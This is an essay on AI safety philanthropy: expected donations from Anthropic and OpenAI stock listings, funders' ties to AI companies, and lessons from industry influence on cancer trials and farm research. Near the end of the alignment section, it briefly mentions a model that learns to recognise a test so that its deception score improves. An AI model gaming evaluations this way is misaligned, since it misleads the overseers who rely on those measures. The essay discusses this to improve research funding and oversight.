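The largest sums haven't arrived yet. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370bn in new philanthropic assets. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, calculated that if donors spent 10 percent of this each year, annual American giving would rise by roughly $40bn. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends,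 but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

Both inputs are uncertain. Berger himself warned in the Asterisk debate that they depend on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. Reich doubted the spending rate, because wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 or 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, $370bn would yield less than $6bn a year. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, which gives them the tax benefit immediately and has no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. Reich acknowledged that people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have an unusually good reason to give quickly.

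Most of the money would go to other causes, but AI safety is such a small field that it wouldn't need much. Three percent of $37bn is $1.1bn, about what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

The pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth shows how quickly such sums can change. When investors valued the company at $380bn in February 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8bn, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent. By June, when Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, the valuation was $965bn, according to Fortune (2026). If the founders' stakes hadn't changed, the same pledge was worth about $97bn. A fall in the share price could reverse the increase just as quickly.

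Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which depends on AI only to the extent that Meta does. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, therefore goes too far, for now, in concluding that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on frontier AI valuations. But organisations are already making decisions on the assumption that the new money will come. Coefficient says it is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready to use it. Resolution, whose only funder is Coefficient, hopes to raise larger sums later from a mixture of sources, and has named the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing as the likely sources of a coming influx. If the money doesn't arrive, organisations that have hired in expectation of it will have to shrink.

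When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had counted on its foundation's Future Fund lost promised grants and had to worry about returning money they had already received. Donations from Anthropic staff should be safer, because nobody could reclaim a gift of legitimately earned stock even if the shares later crashed.

The link to valuations could be useful if valuations rise and fall with the pace of AI progress, because funding would then grow as alignment research became more urgent. But valuations might also fall because of a price war, too much debt or a serious accident caused by a misaligned model. After such an accident, governments and the public would want far more safety research, but the donors who had planned to pay for it would have just lost much of their wealth.

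### Ties between donors and AI companies

Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have owned part of Anthropic. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, they moved a $500m stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. If so, they no longer stand to profit from it personally, but any gains would add to what they can give away. The stake is probably worth much more now, if the vehicle has kept it.

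The funder also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith and others have moved from the funder to the company. Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely isn't, that it has less personal stake in the rivalry between the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which has overlapping interests.

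Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. She has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone is weak evidence of this, because Coefficient rejects many proposals and a funder with no shares to protect might also think that a campaign for a pause would fail. Transformer nonetheless expects donations from Anthropic's staff to favour evaluations, alignment research and practical policy over groups that want to stop the company's work. Most of those donors presumably believe in what Anthropic is doing, or they would have left, so their donations would look much the same whether they were protecting their shares or following their convictions.

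The conflict is sharpest for organisations that check the companies' claims. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has observed that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch does accept money from large AI developers. Several other non-profits had published no policy on gifts from company staff when Transformer looked in March 2026. (Asterisk, like Transformer, discloses that Coefficient funds it, so even some of the journalism about Coefficient's influence depends on its money.)

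### Whether one large funder discourages ambition

Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it held a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act when advances in AI made technical safety research more productive. It was still catching up, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of the work in the meantime. Coefficient also sometimes finds excellent opportunities that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, chooses not to support.

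Interpretability researcher Dan Braun complained more specifically that job and funding incentives are "biased against research ambition". By ambitious work he meant trying to solve fundamental problems, such as the theory of deep learning or a general theory of agents, at the risk of failing completely. Someone doing this could perhaps earn ten times as much by joining a company and working on something less likely to fail. Funders also find it very hard to judge a project with no short-term milestones, especially if the researcher has no conventional record. Braun later stressed that he wasn't blaming grantmakers in particular. He expected the same bias in almost any field, thought Coefficient was actively trying to overcome it, and said that more varied funders would help.

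Nadeau replied that he could quickly think of about $40m in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people who knew the alignment literature well. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in total. He didn't think this settled the question of incentives, but he thought it put some limit on how strong they could be.

His figure can't include Resolution, whose grant alone is four times as large. With that grant included, it is hard to argue that Coefficient is biased against ambitious theory. But Resolution and the mathematicians' institute both have leaders with outstanding records. Tsimerman, for instance, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Neither case shows how funders would treat the kind of person Braun was worried about, an unknown researcher asking for five years to work on a theory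 that most of the field considers hopeless. Resolution will have a small budget for grants to other researchers, which might reach a few such people. The money would still come from Coefficient, but different people would choose who receives it.

This criticism is more about how much depends on Coefficient's present enthusiasm for theory than about whether that enthusiasm is right. If its staff lost interest, Resolution would at first have no other funder to turn to. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. lukeprog says this leaves some of them short even when Coefficient would happily give more, because other money is scarcer. Each dollar from a new donor can then allow a grantee to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

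More funders would also bring problems. Several might unknowingly support the same organisation, and one enthusiastic donor could pay for a project that all the others had rejected as dangerous. A few large funders could avoid most of these problems by sharing information, but they would add little variety if they hired from the same small circle or passed their money to Coefficient. Hazell guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, so new donors who want experienced advice will mostly choose among people who already know one another. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the lead of existing organisations such as Coefficient, mainly because about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

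## Drug research and the questions companies fund

AI companies and philanthropists have paid for alignment research on a large scale for only a few years, so it is hard to measure how their money has changed the field. Drug research has a much longer record. Companies and governments have both paid for many clinical trials, often on the same diseases, and economists have compared what each chose to study.

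*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) tests whether companies avoid drugs with a long commercialisation lag, the time between inventing a drug and selling it. In the five years before the paper was written, American regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind. Companies may be avoiding prevention drugs because of the lag, but prevention may also be harder than treatment, or there may be less demand for it.

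### Why a slow drug earns less

A US patent lasts 20 years. Drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, because a competitor might otherwise patent it first. They then have to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, which for cancer usually means showing that patients live longer. Showing this takes longer when most patients survive for ten years than when most die within two, and the patent runs down in the meantime.

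Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how large the difference in trial length can be. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, funded a trial in patients whose cancer had spread, which took 3 years. The government's National Cancer Institute funded a trial in patients with early, localised cancer, which took 18 years.

Budish and colleagues describe a company's incentive with a quantity they call effective monopoly life. It is the number of years of patent-protected profit the company can expect, discounted to the present:

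effective monopoly life = p × (d^L − d^20) / (1 − d)

Here p is the chance that the drug succeeds, L is the commercialisation lag in years, and d is the value today of a dollar of profit next year, allowing for the risk that a better drug comes along. The company runs the trials if effective monopoly life times yearly profit is at least their cost. For society the formula is p × d^L / (1 − d), which leaves out the 20-year patent term because patients keep benefiting after the patent expires.

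Suppose a company has just patented two drugs, one for each group of prostate patients. Both drugs are certain to work, nothing better will replace them, and everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Years of sales under patent | 17 | 2 |
| Value to the company today, in years of profit | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| Value to society today, in years of benefit | 8.3 | 2.0 |
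| Company's figure as a share of society's | 80% | 17% |

The fast drug is also better for society, because patients get it sooner. But the slow drug is worth a quarter as much as the fast one to society and only a twentieth as much to the company. If each drug earned $300m a year and its trials cost $1bn, the fast drug would be worth about $2bn to the company and the slow one about $100m. The slow drug would have to earn $2.9bn a year to justify its trials.

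American law makes up for some of this. A drug's patent can be extended by half a year for each year in trials. The extension is limited to five years and can't bring patent protection after approval to more than 14 years. In the example, the slow drug would get seven years of protected sales instead of two and would be worth about $290m to the company, still well below the cost of testing it.

The gap widens if the company is more impatient than society. If society discounts at 5 percent and the company at 10, the company's figure falls to 37 percent of society's for the fast drug and 4 percent for the slow one. Budish and colleagues could not tell whether patents or impatience matter more in practice.

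### Survival times and the number of trials

This theory is hard to test because projects that companies never start leave no record. Cancer is an exception because doctors classify patients by the organ affected and how far the disease has spread, and each group's survival time predicts how long a trial would take, even if nobody has run one. Budish and colleagues matched survival data to trials from 1973 to 2011 for 201 such groups.

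Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers, with a rate of about 70 percent, had about 6,000. Cancers that had returned after treatment had more than 17,000, while about 500 trials were for prevention. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost, made little difference.

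About half of all drug trials in 2017 were for cancer drugs, according to *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, so companies do not seem to neglect cancer as a whole. Any shortage is in particular kinds of cancer research.

The pattern could also have innocent explanations. Researchers might have fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat early cancers. Even a funder who cared only about patients would prefer quick results, so a lag could reduce research without anyone making a mistake. Budish and colleagues ran a separate test for each possibility.

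The first test relies on surrogate endpoints, measurements that regulators accept in place of survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, doctors can look at blood cell counts and bone marrow, so a trial can finish early even if the patients live for many years. Among these blood cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials, as it should have if a shortage of ideas explained the pattern. After allowing for differences in survival, blood cancers had on average about twice as many trials as other cancers.

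The deadliest blood cancers had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers. If blood cancers had more trials overall just because they are easier to study, the deadliest ones should have had more too. The result fits the lag explanation better, since a surrogate endpoint saves little time in very deadly cancers. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, although blood cancers are a small group and regulators sometimes accept surrogates for other cancers too.

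The second test compares publicly and privately funded trials. When a group's survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, it had about 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer privately funded ones, so the private decline was about 50 percent larger. (Budish and colleagues report 35 percent because they divide the gap by the private figure instead of the public one.) Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, all but six had public funding, and the dates for those six look like typing errors. The registry doesn't list a sponsor for about half of all trials, which makes the overall public share unreliable but probably affects this comparison less.

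Public money also went disproportionately to cancers with short survival times, though less so. One reason may be a sensible preference for quick results. Another is that many public trials test new uses of existing drugs, so companies' earlier choices limit what governments can test.

The six prevention drugs fit the theory too. Publicly funded trials supported two of them, tamoxifen for breast cancer and BCG for bladder cancer. The other four approvals relied on surrogate endpoints. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting decades for tumours to appear. No company had developed a cancer prevention drug without either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

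*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, says its data contradict this theory. It found that companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of those four often live a long time. But these cancers are also very common, so companies have many potential customers. Budish and colleagues accounted for the number of patients, and their finding also held when they compared early and late stages of a single type of cancer.

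### What long trials may cost

Budish and colleagues also roughly estimated the harm. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially where survival was already fairly good. They assumed that survival for other cancers would have improved as much if their trials had been equally short. Under that assumption, the five-year survival rate for other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, giving each patient about 1.07 extra years of life. For Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, the loss was about 890,000 life-years, worth $89bn at $100,000 each.

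The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $7bn to $172bn, or 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years at the same value per life-year. The estimate covers all the losses from long trials. Shorter trials would help patients even if every funder put patients first, so only part of the loss comes from companies being less willing to wait than society is. Budish and colleagues don't estimate how large that part is.

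The calculation also assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as the ones for blood cancers. A bad surrogate can attract a lot of research that helps nobody. Levels of a protein called PSA, for instance, tend to rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower a patient's PSA without extending the patient's life.

Finding good surrogates is slow research that companies have little reason to fund. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government paid for over several decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Regulators later accepted both as surrogates, so companies could test drugs such as statins without waiting to see who had a heart attack. A company that had paid for the study would have passed most of the benefit to its competitors. Budish and colleagues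 consider two other remedies. One is to subsidise research with long lags. The other is to start the patent term when a drug reaches the market, though this would not make companies less impatient.

### Agenda capture beyond cancer

In a review summarised by the University of Sydney (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for similar patterns in other fields. They searched three research databases up to September 2017 and included 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour products, processes or activities they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how companies had promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

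Food companies, for example, tend to pay for research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, as Fabbri explains in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. A snack with added fibre is easier to sell than a habit of eating vegetables. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an earlier study by Fabbri, which found that 40 percent of food-industry projects focused on lack of exercise and only 10 percent on highly processed food.

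Fabbri and colleagues grouped the articles by theme and did not calculate an average effect, so their review shows that the pattern appears in several industries but not how strong it is. The topic comparisons also can't show whether funding changed researchers' agendas or went to researchers whose agendas already suited the funder. Surveys may miss outside influences on research because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out, researchers may not notice them. The paper also notes that studies disagree on whether business has skewed university research.

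A company that makes an expensive drug has little reason to find out whether patients can take it for less time. *Independent cancer research in low- and middle-income countries* describes SONIA, a trial in advanced breast cancer that tested whether doctors could save an expensive type of drug for the second round of treatment. Waiting controlled the disease for about as long as giving the drug first, and it cost much less.

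### How sponsors affect the results

A sponsor's interests can affect a study's answer even after the question is chosen. Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence on this for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

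Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than independent studies to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would be expected to do so. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and that on conclusions as low. They had too little data to say much about side effects.

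Poor methods did not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss some kind of industry bias. Another possible explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better.

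*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) got around this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For instance, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker or marketer was involved. This is about half the average advantage that drugs had over the placebo or the weakest drug in the same trial (0.35). The estimate falls to 0.15 if a conflict-of-interest statement alone doesn't count as sponsorship. For example, in trials involving the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31 percent on placebo. In other paroxetine trials, the figures were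 25 and 23 percent.

Missing trials seem to explain most of the difference. In the characteristics that trial reports record, Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, trial lengths or patients that favoured their own drugs. But sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while for other trials a drug's performance hardly affected publication. Oostrom estimates that publishing every trial might remove about 90 percent of the difference. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on assuming that only one trial in four was available and that the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones researchers have found.

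In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing trials that researchers had not publicly registered before enrolling patients. Registration was meant to stop trials with unwelcome results from going unreported. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the change to about 0.07 afterwards, and it was close to zero in registered trials.

Registration may not explain all of the improvement. Publication norms were changing at the same time, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Researchers had registered only about 12 percent of the trials in the sample, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could be chance. Many registered trials still go unreported. Oostrom's sample contained results for just 23 percent of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010.

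A company's choice of what to compare its drug with affects both the question a trial answers and the result. Oostrom found that companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Even if all these trials were honest and well run, doctors would still not know whether a rival's drug works better. Registration can't fix this, because companies don't register trials they decide not to run.

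### The case for company trials

Companies fund an estimated 70 percent of clinical trials, according to Oostrom. In the United States, they fund six times as many as the federal government (Devji and Busse, 2017, *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*). A late-stage trial costs $35m on average, and one estimate puts the total research cost of an approved drug at $2.6bn. If companies withdrew, governments would have to spend far more or patients would get fewer new drugs. Oostrom doesn't claim that restricting company funding would make patients better off, because it might also reduce innovation.

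There is also good evidence that companies run trials competently. Lundh and colleagues' results on blinding are one example. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, found no cluster of results just above the threshold for statistical significance among drug trials in the main American registry. Such a cluster would suggest that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a publishable result. This can't rule out other problems, but it fits Oostrom's finding that bias comes mainly from which trials are published.

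Drugs that can be developed quickly for late-stage cancer are also valuable. Two more months matter to someone who expected to live for ten, and a drug that a company develops for one group of patients can later help another. Regulators approved tamoxifen as a cancer treatment while it was still under patent, and a publicly funded trial later showed that it could also prevent breast cancer. *Cancer, Clinical Trials, and Canada* makes a similar case for having both kinds of funder. It credits companies with improving care, but argues that academic groups are more committed to testing whether patients can manage with less treatment, fewer side effects and lower costs.

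### What carries over to alignment

Some alignment problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, such as models whose work no human expert can check. A company that studies those problems now must wait to use the answers in a product, much as a drug company must wait when it tests a drug on patients who will live for many years.

The comparison depends a lot on how soon such systems arrive. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a benefit three years away keeps about 75 percent of its value, while one 18 years away keeps about 18 percent. If a company expects these systems by 2030, ordinary discounting doesn't explain why it would ignore the problem. If they are 20 years away, the lag could matter as much as it does for early-stage cancer. People who expect very capable AI soon should therefore put less weight on this explanation for gaps in company research, and more on spillovers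 or on competition to release the next model.

The 20-year patent clock has no close equivalent in alignment. Companies publish many of their alignment methods and gain mostly a better product and a short head start. A long lag could still reduce their share of the benefit. A company may profit for some months from a method that improves its current model before others copy it, but if the method is for a model five years away, competitors have five years to learn it.

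Drug companies also have to finish their trials before they can sell a drug, so when a company avoids a slow trial, patients go without the drug. AI developers don't have to pass a trial of similar length and rigour before they release a model. If one avoids a slow alignment question, it can still release the model, and the public ends up using a system that nobody has tested for that problem.

Outcome bias would be harder to detect in alignment research than in medicine, and a bias as large as the one in psychiatric trials could easily go unnoticed. Oostrom could compare sponsors because different organisations had tested the same drugs and measured patients' symptoms on standard scales. Alignment researchers have no agreed scale for how well a model's aims match its developer's, and outsiders rarely get the same access as a developer's own staff.

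AI companies could adopt registration without waiting for a law, by listing each safety test before they run it and reporting the results afterward. This would be hard to enforce. Journals could insist on registration for drug trials because drug companies need journal articles to promote their products to doctors, but an AI company can post its results on its own website without a journal's approval.

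Surrogate endpoints may be the most useful idea for alignment research to borrow from drug research. Alignment researchers already have rough versions, including deliberately misaligned test models and experiments in which people or weaker models supervise stronger ones. With these, they can study problems that may arise in later systems. But they can't yet check the results against the outcome that matters, as doctors could eventually compare blood pressure with heart attacks. A measure of deception could mislead, as PSA levels can in prostate cancer. For example, training might improve a model's score only because the model has learned to recognise the test.

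A measure that reliably predicted how future models behave would help every developer, so no single company would capture much of its value. That makes it a good candidate for public funding, as the Framingham study was. But governments would probably have to choose such work deliberately, because public funders of cancer research also ran fewer trials when results took longer.

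## Farm research: falling public budgets and restricted seeds

Public money paid for much of the research behind modern farming because farmers could rarely pay for it themselves. A single farm is too small to run a laboratory, and if a farmer bred a better wheat, the neighbours would soon grow it too. Since 2002, American public spending on farm research has fallen by about a third, while company spending has grown. We can therefore use farming, unlike drug research, to see which questions get less attention when the mix of funders changes.

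### The shift to private money

*Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* (Nelson and Fuglie, 2022) shows public spending falling from a peak of $7.64bn in 2002 to $5.16bn in 2019, roughly its 1970 level. Both figures are in 2019 dollars, adjusted for changes in research costs such as scientists' pay and laboratory materials. Spending doesn't seem to have recovered since. An American Enterprise Institute study, cited in SAN's *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural research*, puts 2023 spending 32 percent below the peak. Much of the decline seems to have come from state governments, which often cut research to balance their budgets.

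Company spending on food and farm research rose from $6.0bn in 2003 to $11.8bn in 2013, adjusted for inflation, according to Clancy, Fuglie and Heisey (2016), in *U.S. Agricultural R&D in an Era of Falling Public Funding*. Public institutions did about half of all food and farm research from 1970 to 2008, but less than 30 percent in 2013. Companies had more to gain from research because they could now patent plants and genes, advances in genetics gave them more to patent, and growing export markets let them spread the cost over more customers.

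The change was smaller for farmers than those totals suggest. Nearly half of the private money comes from food manufacturers, and developing products such as breakfast cereal doesn't raise farm yields. For research that farms use directly, the public share had fallen only to between 40 and 45 percent by 2013, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *World Spending on Agricultural Research and Development*.

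The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural and Food Research and Development Expenditures in the United States* covers public spending to 2021 and food companies' spending to 2022, but its figures for the companies that supply farms with seed, chemicals and machinery stop in 2014. Those industries have changed so much that the agency can't yet produce comparable estimates for later years. Without official figures for these companies, which are the most relevant ones, it is hard to tell whether company money has made up for the decline in public funding since 2014.

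The shift extends beyond the United States. Companies paid for 32 percent of the world's food and farm research in 1980 and 49 percent in 2021, according to GEMS, a research group at the University of Minnesota.

### What companies fund and what they leave

| Research area in the US | Who pays | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food manufacturing and farm machinery | Almost entirely companies | They sell the resulting products |
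| Crops | Companies and the public, about equally | Some seed is easy to charge for and some isn't |
| Animal medicines | Mostly companies | Patents protect new drugs |
| Animal breeding | Mostly the public, less so for poultry | Breeders of cattle keep less of the benefit |
| Environment, nutrition, food safety and rural communities | Almost entirely the public | The benefits go to people who aren't customers |

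Even within crop research, companies concentrate on a few plants. *The Complementary Roles of the Public and Private Sectors* (King, Toole and Fuglie, 2012) cites a 2001 survey in which three-quarters of private breeding money went to corn, soybeans and cotton. These are the largest American seed markets. Corn also brings repeat sales, because hybrid corn yields exceptionally well for only one generation and farmers buy new seed every year. Wheat farmers can save part of the harvest and plant it, so a company that sells them a better variety may sell it only once.

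Soybeans come close to a before-and-after test of whether exclusive rights to seed draw companies into breeding. Like wheat, soybeans produce seed that farmers can replant, and until 1970 university breeders developed almost all varieties. That year, Congress gave breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. By the 1990s, companies developed more than 80 percent of new soybean varieties (Fuglie and Toole, 2014, *The Evolving Institutional Structure of Public and Private Agricultural Research*). Stronger patents and genetic engineering arrived during the same period, so the 1970 law can't explain the whole increase. The soybean history is still better evidence than a comparison of what companies and universities publish, because it shows companies moving into a subject after they became able to keep more of its benefits.

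Public institutions also changed direction, and many closed or shrank their breeding programmes as private varieties of crops like soybeans multiplied. A 1994 survey found 1,499 plant breeders in companies and 706 in public institutions. Four-fifths of the company breeders were developing varieties for farmers to plant, while public breeders did most of the slower work on breeding methods and on improving the parent plants.

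State research stations devoted about two-thirds of their work to farm production in the 1970s and 1980s, but devote only about half today. The Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity* calls this a mistake and argues that the government should spend more on raising yields and cutting farmers' costs. Much of the other half goes to nutrition, the environment and economics. Companies do little research on these subjects, so Nelson and Arrow's reasoning would support at least some of the change. But company research covers farm production unevenly. Public breeders in South Dakota have developed oats with higher yields and better disease resistance, work that a seed company's spending on corn doesn't replace.

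Poor countries have the least research of their own. In 1980, low-income countries spent $7.50 on food and farm research for every $100 spent elsewhere. By 2021 that had fallen to 98 cents, partly because countries that grew richer had left the group. Companies based in rich countries do most of the world's private farm research, and they have good reason to breed for their main customers' soils and pests. A corn variety bred to resist insects in Iowa may do badly against those in Kenya.

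Evidence from farm suppliers gives little support to the idea that companies underinvest less in research when their industry is concentrated, as frontier AI is. The four largest seed companies increased their share of the world market from 21 percent in 1994 to 54 percent in 2009, but the industry's research spending fell from 11.0 to 10.5 percent of sales. The chemical, animal medicine and farm machinery industries also became more concentrated, with little change in the share of sales spent on research.

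Competing companies have sometimes shared slow research. American corn breeders depended on a narrow range of plants, and no company wanted to pay to bring in useful genes from foreign varieties. In 1994, companies and public institutions formed a consortium to share the work. Public scientists find promising foreign plants, each company crosses them with its own best lines, and the members share the results. Competitors can't easily reconstruct a company's original line from the cross, so companies can take part without giving away their best lines. The federal government contributes about $500,000 a year, and the companies contribute work of similar value.

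### Whether public research attracts company money

Fuglie and Toole reviewed nine statistical studies of public and private farm research. In seven, more public research went with more private research, which suggests that public funding draws in private funding ("crowding in"). The other two found that one kind of funding displaced the other ("crowding out"). One of these covered seven European countries, and the other covered American university bioscientists, who tended to get less public money when they got more from companies. Clancy and colleagues estimated that each public dollar led to about 70 cents of extra private spending.

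The effect of public research on private research seems to depend a lot on the kind of research. Across 84 farm products, private work on new varieties tended to be higher where there was more public work on basic breeding, and lower where there was more public work on new varieties. A study of China found a similar pattern. A public laboratory that discovers how a plant resists disease gives companies something to build on, whereas one that releases a finished variety competes with them. Fuglie and Toole nonetheless thought the studies were too few and too varied to support firm conclusions. Promising science could also attract public and private funders independently.

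Company money affected the Agriculture Department projects it paid for, but it doesn't seem to have shifted the rest of the department's research, at least at first. Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign joint research agreements with companies. In the first ten years, the department's joint projects and small-business grants leaned towards uses for crops after harvest and away from nutrition and natural resources. Over the same period, the department's own research moved slightly towards nutrition and the environment.

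### What a public dollar returns

Clancy and colleagues report that public farm research returns 20 to 60 percent a year, with a median estimate of 40 percent. At an interest rate of 40 percent, $1bn would grow to about $20,000 trillion in 50 years, which is more than a hundred times the world's annual output and more than any research budget has returned.

The confusion comes from the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project's future benefits are worth what the project cost. Suppose $1 of research brings 40 cents of benefit every year for 50 years. Its internal rate of return is 40 percent, but the money would only compound at that rate if people could reinvest each year's 40 cents at 40 percent. If they earn 3 percent on it instead, they have about $45 after 50 years, as if the original dollar had grown by 8 percent a year, which is still a good return but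 a much less striking one.

Benefit-cost ratios are harder to misread. In the example, the benefits are worth about $10 today at a discount rate of 3 percent. Nelson and Fuglie cite an average of $20 in benefits per dollar of American public farm research between 1900 and 2011. According to FERN's *Dwindling funds imperil the ‘slow magic’ of agri-food research*, the economist Philip Pardey, who wants the government to double the Agriculture Department's research budget, uses a median of $7.51 from dozens of studies.

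Either ratio could still be too high. A study overstates the return if it credits public laboratories with gains that came from companies or other countries' research, and a median overstates it if economists mostly evaluated programmes that had succeeded. The average return over a century may also differ from the return on the next dollar. But public farm research would be worth funding even if Pardey's figure were three times too high.

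The cuts may have hurt farm productivity. Lehner (2026), in *The Case for More Ag Research*, cites an Iowa State University analysis of official data in which American farm productivity fell by 6 percent between 2009 and 2019. Possible causes, according to the analysis, were the decline in public funding and a shift of research away from productivity. Pardey and his co-author Vincent Smith add that a good deal of research is needed just to stop yields from falling, because pests and diseases keep developing resistance.

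Long lags make all of this hard to test. A new crop variety can take a decade to develop, so farmers might not notice the effects of cancelling a project in 2005 until 2015 or later. Fuglie and Toole had official data up to 2011 and saw few signs of a slowdown, although public spending on production research had been roughly flat since the 1980s. A government that cut alignment research might likewise see no harm for several years and conclude that the money had been wasted.

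Public money also comes with political risk. The Hatch programme gives state research stations more than $250m a year. According to Benson (2022), in *Agricultural Research*, a formula based on farm and rural population sets each state's share, states must match the money, and each university sets its own priorities. In April 2026, the White House proposed ending the programme, complaining of "pet projects" on subjects such as environmental justice. House Republicans have since advanced a bill that would largely preserve it.

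One of the few available comparisons, cited by the Breakthrough Institute, found that Hatch money, which is distributed by formula, raised farm productivity more than competitive grants did. Steady funding lets a university maintain field sites and run long experiments, and local researchers may know better than distant officials what their farmers need.

### Seeds that scientists could buy but not study

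By 2008, more than half of American corn contained a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce its own insecticide. Buyers had to sign an agreement, summarised on a tag on every bag, that prohibited research. Public scientists had always been free to buy and test commercial seeds, pesticides and machines, but they needed the company's permission to test these seeds.

In February 2009, 24 corn insect specialists from public institutions in 17 states complained to the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates transgenic crops. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions", in a statement reprinted in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010). They kept their names off the public record because nearly all of them needed companies' cooperation for their work. According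 to GMWatch's *How biotech companies control research on GM crops*, a second statement, about a corn sold by Pioneer Hi-Bred, had 26 signatories from 16 states. Accounts of the episode therefore give both numbers.

Companies did allow some studies, but universities had to negotiate each one. Comparing several companies' seeds required all of them to agree, and any company could pull out if its product was doing badly. A scientist who found something unexpected had to ask permission again before following it up. Sappington and colleagues say that many scientists wouldn't start an important experiment without a guarantee that they could finish it, and hesitated to propose one in a grant application.

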